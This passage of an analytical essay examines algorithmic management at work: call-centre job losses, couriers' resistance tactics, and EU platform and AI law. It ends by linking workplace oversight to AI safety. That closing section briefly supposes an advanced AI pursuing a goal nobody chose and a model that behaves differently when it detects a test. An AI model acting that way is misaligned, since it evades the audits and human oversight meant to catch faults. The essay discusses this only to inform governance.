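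More recently, Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, so AI is a plausible cause, though there may be others. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. In the Philippines, however, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association figure cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (*The Straits Times*, 2026).

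A fall of about 5% in nearly three years is a real loss, but far smaller than the change in what AI can do. Replacement and closer management can also happen in the same call centre. Jarrahi and colleagues mention voice-analysis software that assesses whether call-centre staff express enough empathy. A company could give its simplest calls to a chatbot and use such software on the staff who handle the rest. Those staff would then have fewer colleagues, harder calls and stricter supervision.

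### How the 2021 argument has aged

The claim that organisations choose how to use AI has held up, except that competition can narrow their choices, as the authors partly anticipated. They described companies adopting algorithmic management to keep up with rivals, even where it was neither welcome nor necessary. Stronger AI increases that pressure. A translation agency whose competitors charge a tenth of its price can still choose which workers to keep and how to treat them, but it may no longer be able to refuse to use AI.

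The description of adoption as usually top-down fits current AI less well, because employees can now bring in AI themselves. Newlands' Zurich team plans to study people who build their own agents before their employer has any rules. Such tools can also reduce the need for management. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, software developers who adopted AI spent less time on project management and coordination and more on technical work, which made their work more autonomous. A scheduling system imposed on workers tends to reduce their autonomy.

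One of the article's forecasts has held up poorly. Jarrahi and colleagues expected machines to take the more mundane, data-heavy tasks and leave people with those that need social intelligence, tacit understanding or imagination. There is some support for this in job advertisements in China, which have shifted towards creativity and problem-solving. But writing was among the first freelance skills to lose demand, and AI agents now complete many whole projects that clients once paid professionals to do. Jarrahi and colleagues expected managers to become "strategic and creative thinkers", but managers can't assume that this work will be left for them.

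The authors also cited the view that it is almost impossible to build a relationship of goodwill with an algorithmic manager. Language models are now much better at sounding sympathetic, so conversation is less of an obstacle. Goodwill at work also depends on what a manager can do for a worker, such as swapping a shift or overlooking one late delivery, and software can do that only if the employer gives it the authority.

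The account of power therefore still applies to people who have a job, and probably to more of them as AI makes more of their managers' decisions. It applies much less to a freelance translator whose clients have stopped sending work, because the translator no longer has a manager or an app to negotiate with.

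## What can workers and regulators do about it?

Suppose scheduling software gives a supermarket cashier a four-hour shift at two days' notice, and the shop manager can neither explain nor change it. In the 2021 article on algorithmic management, Jarrahi and colleagues argue that the power of workers and managers now depends partly on whether they understand the system, can challenge its output and can get information about it.

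### The skills to question an algorithm

Jarrahi and colleagues call these skills algorithmic competencies. Some are analytical, such as reading the sales forecast behind a rota. Others involve critical thinking, especially not assuming that the system is right. The most advanced include auditing and altering an algorithm.

Employers largely decide who learns these skills, and the authors warn that a company may train only a few people. For example, analysts at the supermarket's head office might learn to adjust the forecast while shop managers just apply it.

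People who have the skills may still not use them. Some lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it seems to weaken when people can modify the result. Others accept results without asking what produced them, especially when they are too busy to check. Jarrahi and colleagues call this cognitive complacency, but add that it may often be a form of helplessness.

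The right remedy depends on why a worker doesn't query a target. Training might help a warehouse worker who doesn't query it because it looks scientific, but not one who already understands the situation and keeps quiet because the last person to query it lost shifts. The two look the same to the employer because neither complains.

### Why it is hard to see how decisions are made

Jarrahi and colleagues distinguish technical from organisational opacity. Technical opacity comes partly from the complexity of machine learning and partly from habit, because people stop asking about a system's design once they use it daily. Researchers in "explainable AI" try to address the complexity with two kinds of explanation. A local explanation covers one result, such as why the software rejected a particular CV, while a global explanation covers the factors that affect the model's results overall. Both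 have mostly helped developers find faults. A rejected applicant is more likely to want to know whether the software made a mistake and who can correct it.

Organisational opacity arises when a company withholds information or never had it, for example because it rents the software from a vendor. The authors give the example of a Microsoft "productivity score" that an employer could use to rate staff by how much they used products such as Word and Teams. That rule is simple enough to explain in a sentence, but employees can't object to a score they don't know about.

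Companies can also use technical complexity as an excuse for organisational secrecy. Current language models make this easier because they can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how a system reached its decision. But they also help workers, who can ask a chatbot to explain a long technical document. In *Reimagining the future of work*, a 2026 podcast from the Institute for Ethics in AI, the host describes domestic workers in the United States who learned to build AI tools for their community and are now testing them. Using AI in these ways reduces the skills problem, but workers still can't see information that their employer refuses to disclose.

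### What the 2021 article proposes

In the article, Jarrahi and colleagues first suggest audits, in which someone examines a system's past decisions for bias so that the company can correct it. They recommend that organisations audit continuously and hold regular discussions in which the people affected assess the system together. Participatory design involves workers earlier, while the company is still choosing what the software should do. Jarrahi and colleagues also expect algorithmic management to become a pressing concern for labour law, because without specific rules workers have limited access to information about which algorithms their employer uses.

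Evidence from Germany offers some support for worker participation. In the Institute for Ethics in AI podcast, the labour lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl points out that most businesses buy their AI systems and must then adapt them to their own work. He says German employers who do this with their works council, a body that represents employees inside a company, often end up with software that staff accept and use. They may also avoid switching on intrusive features by accident. Adams-Prassl campaigns for participation rights and was describing successes, so we can't tell from his account how often consultation fails. This approach also requires a works council, which a courier may not have.

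The authors' most radical suggestion, at the end of the article, is that research carried out with workers might identify cases where organisations should resist the pressure to copy their rivals and not adopt algorithmic management at all. They don't say which cases. One candidate is a decision that depends on context the software can't record, such as whether to dismiss a courier for repeated lateness.

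### Does information help people who have little power?

Jarrahi and colleagues overstate the case when they write that an individual's power at work will depend on the ability to understand and interact with algorithmic systems, and their own remark about helplessness suggests why. A courier who learns how much a late delivery lowers their score can ride faster, quit or ask the platform to change the rule. Only a rule change would improve the job for everyone, and the platform can ignore a request from one courier.

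Knowing the rule can even make things worse. Ferrari and Graham (2021) report in *Fissures in Algorithmic Power* that a food courier at one of their workshops described riding very fast, and sometimes running red lights, to reach performance targets. The courier knew about the targets but could not change them, and took more risks to meet them.

Platforms nevertheless act as though this information is valuable. Jarrahi and colleagues cite research on Berlin couriers which found that platforms' control of information about pay algorithms helped prevent workers from organising. Couriers who can compare how the app pays each of them may discover a shared grievance. Disclosure is therefore likely to be more useful to a union or works council than to an individual worker. The comparison of wearable devices in the previous section also fits this view, since workers with strong bargaining power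 got better results from similar technology.

*A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of the options for German law in Internet Policy Review, argues that transparency must come with enforceable rights, including human review and protection against unexplained deactivation. This seems right, but the paper doesn't test it. A good test would compare similar workplaces where staff received the same information but had different rights to act on it.

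### Couriers who expect to leave

Newlands' interviews with migrant couriers show another reason people might not fight for better conditions. *This isn't forever for me* (online 2022, print 2024) draws on 37 semi-structured interviews with migrants who delivered food for Foodora in Norway and Sweden. In such interviews, the researcher prepares questions but can depart from them.

The couriers had often struggled to find other work because they knew little about local jobs, did not speak the language or had qualifications that employers did not recognise. They did not see being hired by Foodora as a sign that they were employable locally. Almost all expected to keep the job only for a short time.

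Newlands found that how long workers expected to stay in the job affected how they coped with its physical and emotional demands and with what it meant for their identity. A trained engineer who expects to deliver pizzas for one winter can still feel like an engineer, which is harder for one who expects to do it for ten years.

But the couriers did not think the job would help them leave. They believed that local employers would not value the experience, or would even see it as evidence of poor skills or poor integration. They also perceived widespread discrimination and had to rethink their prospects because of it. The interviews record what couriers believed, so they don't show how employers actually judged such experience or how many couriers soon found other work.

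People who plan to leave may not organise, because a campaign for better pay could take longer than a courier intends to stay. This is an inference, as the study was about employability rather than collective action. *Same Job, Different Conditions*, a study of couriers in Gothenburg, found that those born abroad were often unsure where to get help, rarely used formal support and relied on informal networks.

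However, Foodora's employed couriers in Norway have a collective agreement, which Fafo's *Package delivery under pressure* lists among the main agreements for delivery workers. *Power relations in app-based food delivery in Norway* (Jesnes, 2025) uses the company to study what happens when an app-based business enters a well-organised labour market. Temporary workers can evidently benefit from a union agreement, perhaps because the union remains when individual members leave. Planning to leave may also make some couriers bolder, since they have less to lose.

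### How platform workers resist

Ferrari and Graham give a fuller account of resistance, based on interviews, surveys and workshops in Europe, Africa and Asia, as well as other people's studies. They thank Newlands for comments on a draft. They use "fissures" for moments when an algorithm does not govern as its owners intended, and describe three ways workers cause them.

Manipulation means breaking the platform's rules. Some Uber drivers used software that faked their GPS position to inflate fares. In a Chinese study, about 40% of ride-hailing drivers had installed apps that choose jobs automatically or had registered their vehicle on several devices. These apps did not guarantee a higher income, and drivers who break the rules can lose their accounts or face legal trouble.

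Subversion means exploiting the rules without breaking them. Drivers at an airport in Washington switched off their apps together for a minute or two, so that the software detected a shortage and raised fares. Upwork took a screenshot at a random moment in each ten-minute period, so one freelancer waited for the screenshot and then had the rest of the period free. Another watched YouTube on a second screen that the software didn't capture. These tricks require some of the competencies Jarrahi and colleagues describe.

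Disruption is open collective action, such as a strike. Deliveroo used an algorithm to direct London couriers to wait near popular restaurants so that they could collect orders quickly. This unintentionally gave a scattered workforce places to meet, and in August 2016 the couriers used them to organise against a change to payment per delivery.

Ferrari and Graham claim only that these practices exist, not that they are common, and they stress that a fissure is not the same as worker power. Beating a target can make targets seem normal. Strikes spread quickly but collapse quickly, partly because so many workers leave. This gives some support to the inference about temporary couriers. Solidarity can also turn into coercion. In South Africa, some couriers told the researchers that strikers had vandalised the bikes of colleagues who kept working.

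Most of these tricks also leave the rule in place. They don't last as long as a right that a court will enforce, because a platform can detect fake locations or change how it sets fares, and then the workers have to start again.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers people who work through digital platforms. It makes employee status easier for them to claim, because if facts indicate that a platform directs and controls them, the platform must prove that they are not employees. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people too. Several of these rules resemble the article's 2021 proposals, as the table shows, but this is not evidence that the article influenced the directive or that Newlands supports it.

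| Proposal in the 2021 article | Closest rule in the directive |
|---|---|
| Audit systems regularly | Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved |
| Give workers information | Platforms must disclose, in plain language, the main factors in automated decisions and their relative importance |
| Let workers help to assess the system | Platforms must seek workers' views when they assess risks to personal data |
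| Let workers challenge outputs | Workers can get an explanation and speak to a contact person who has the authority to deal with the case |
| Avoid algorithmic management in some cases | Platforms may not process data on emotional states or private conversations, or try to predict whether someone will take collective action |

The last pair matches least well, because the directive bans certain uses of data and leaves platforms free to manage by algorithm.

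Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Algorithms can deactivate workers by mistake. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, where the directive does not apply. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

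A human decision offers little protection if the person approves whatever the software recommends, as overworked people tend to do. The European Union rules partly address this. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, give them the training and authority to override those decisions, and not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. However, these safeguards apply to those who oversee and evaluate the system. For suspensions, the directive requires only that a human make the decision, so a platform might try to comply by using a clerk who has thirty seconds per case.

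Some harmful decisions are also hard to notice. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stay on a marketplace for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. A lower search ranking may have caused this, or clients may have less work to offer. Workers will find it difficult to use the right to an explanation when nobody has told them that there was a decision.

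Subcontracting causes a different problem, which *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) examines in German food delivery. The directive requires equal protection for people who work through an intermediary, but lets each country decide how to provide it. Bronowicka and Kocher support a proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to make platforms employ their couriers directly.

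Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Sweden, where Newlands interviewed some of the couriers, has met parts of the directive. Norway is not a member state. Workers generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their own country has written it into law.

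Older laws already offer some protection. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers who missed shifts, even if they were ill or on strike. The software did not record why they were absent. Simet and Bacciarelli also report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

The directive does not help the supermarket cashier, whose employer isn't a platform. The EU's AI Act is more relevant. As adopted in 2024, it classes many AI systems used to recruit workers, monitor them or allocate their tasks as high-risk, and requires employers to assign oversight of these systems to people with suitable training and authority. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus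 on AI has been published*. Jarrahi and colleagues observed in 2021 that the public knew more about gig platforms than about everyday workplace software, and EU law currently covers gig platforms better too.

### What this adds to debates about AI risk

The 2021 article's most useful idea for AI governance in general is probably "agency laundering", a term that Jarrahi and colleagues take from Rubel and others (2019). It means blaming an automated system for a decision that people made, as when Stanford's "algorithm" was blamed for a committee's vaccine rules. Ferrari and Graham describe platforms that blame software glitches for underpaid wages or action against unions. The remedy is to hold whoever deploys a system responsible for what it does.

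That principle would also apply to a company whose AI agent caused serious damage, but it would not prevent the damage. The idea of agency laundering assumes a human decision to uncover. If an advanced system pursued a goal that nobody had chosen, investigators might find careless decisions about training or deployment, but no person who had wanted the outcome. The research on workplaces is about harms that people such as couriers and cashiers already bear, often with little say in the system that causes them. It does not address whether an AI system will pursue a goal nobody chose, or how to stop that from happening.

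Labour governance and work on catastrophic risk could compete for legislators' time and for inspectors who understand AI. The directive requires governments to provide expertise in algorithmic management, and an expert who spends a year investigating courier ratings cannot spend that year testing a frontier model. Which work should come first depends on how likely one thinks it is that AI will soon cause a catastrophe.

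The delay to the AI Act's employment rules is not good evidence of such competition, however. Workers had to wait longer because legislators wanted to lighten the rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the amendments' aims as simplifying the law, reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with problems of implementation. The same package also addressed present harms by banning AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains.

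The case for sharing tools between the two fields is stronger. Cant, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues approach AI governance from the workplace because huge numbers of people will have their first sustained contact with AI there. This makes workplaces a good source of evidence on whether human oversight works. Regulators could measure how often overseers at delivery platforms override the software, what happens to their careers when they do, and whether they have enough time to judge each case. These measurements would also be useful to anyone who plans to rely on human overseers for more dangerous systems.

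Disclosure transfers fairly well too, since outsiders can't check a rating system or a frontier model without information from the company. Audits transfer less well. An auditor of courier suspensions can study thousands of past decisions, hear from the people affected and get wrongly suspended accounts restored. An auditor looking for catastrophic risks has to find the fault before it causes harm, possibly in a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.
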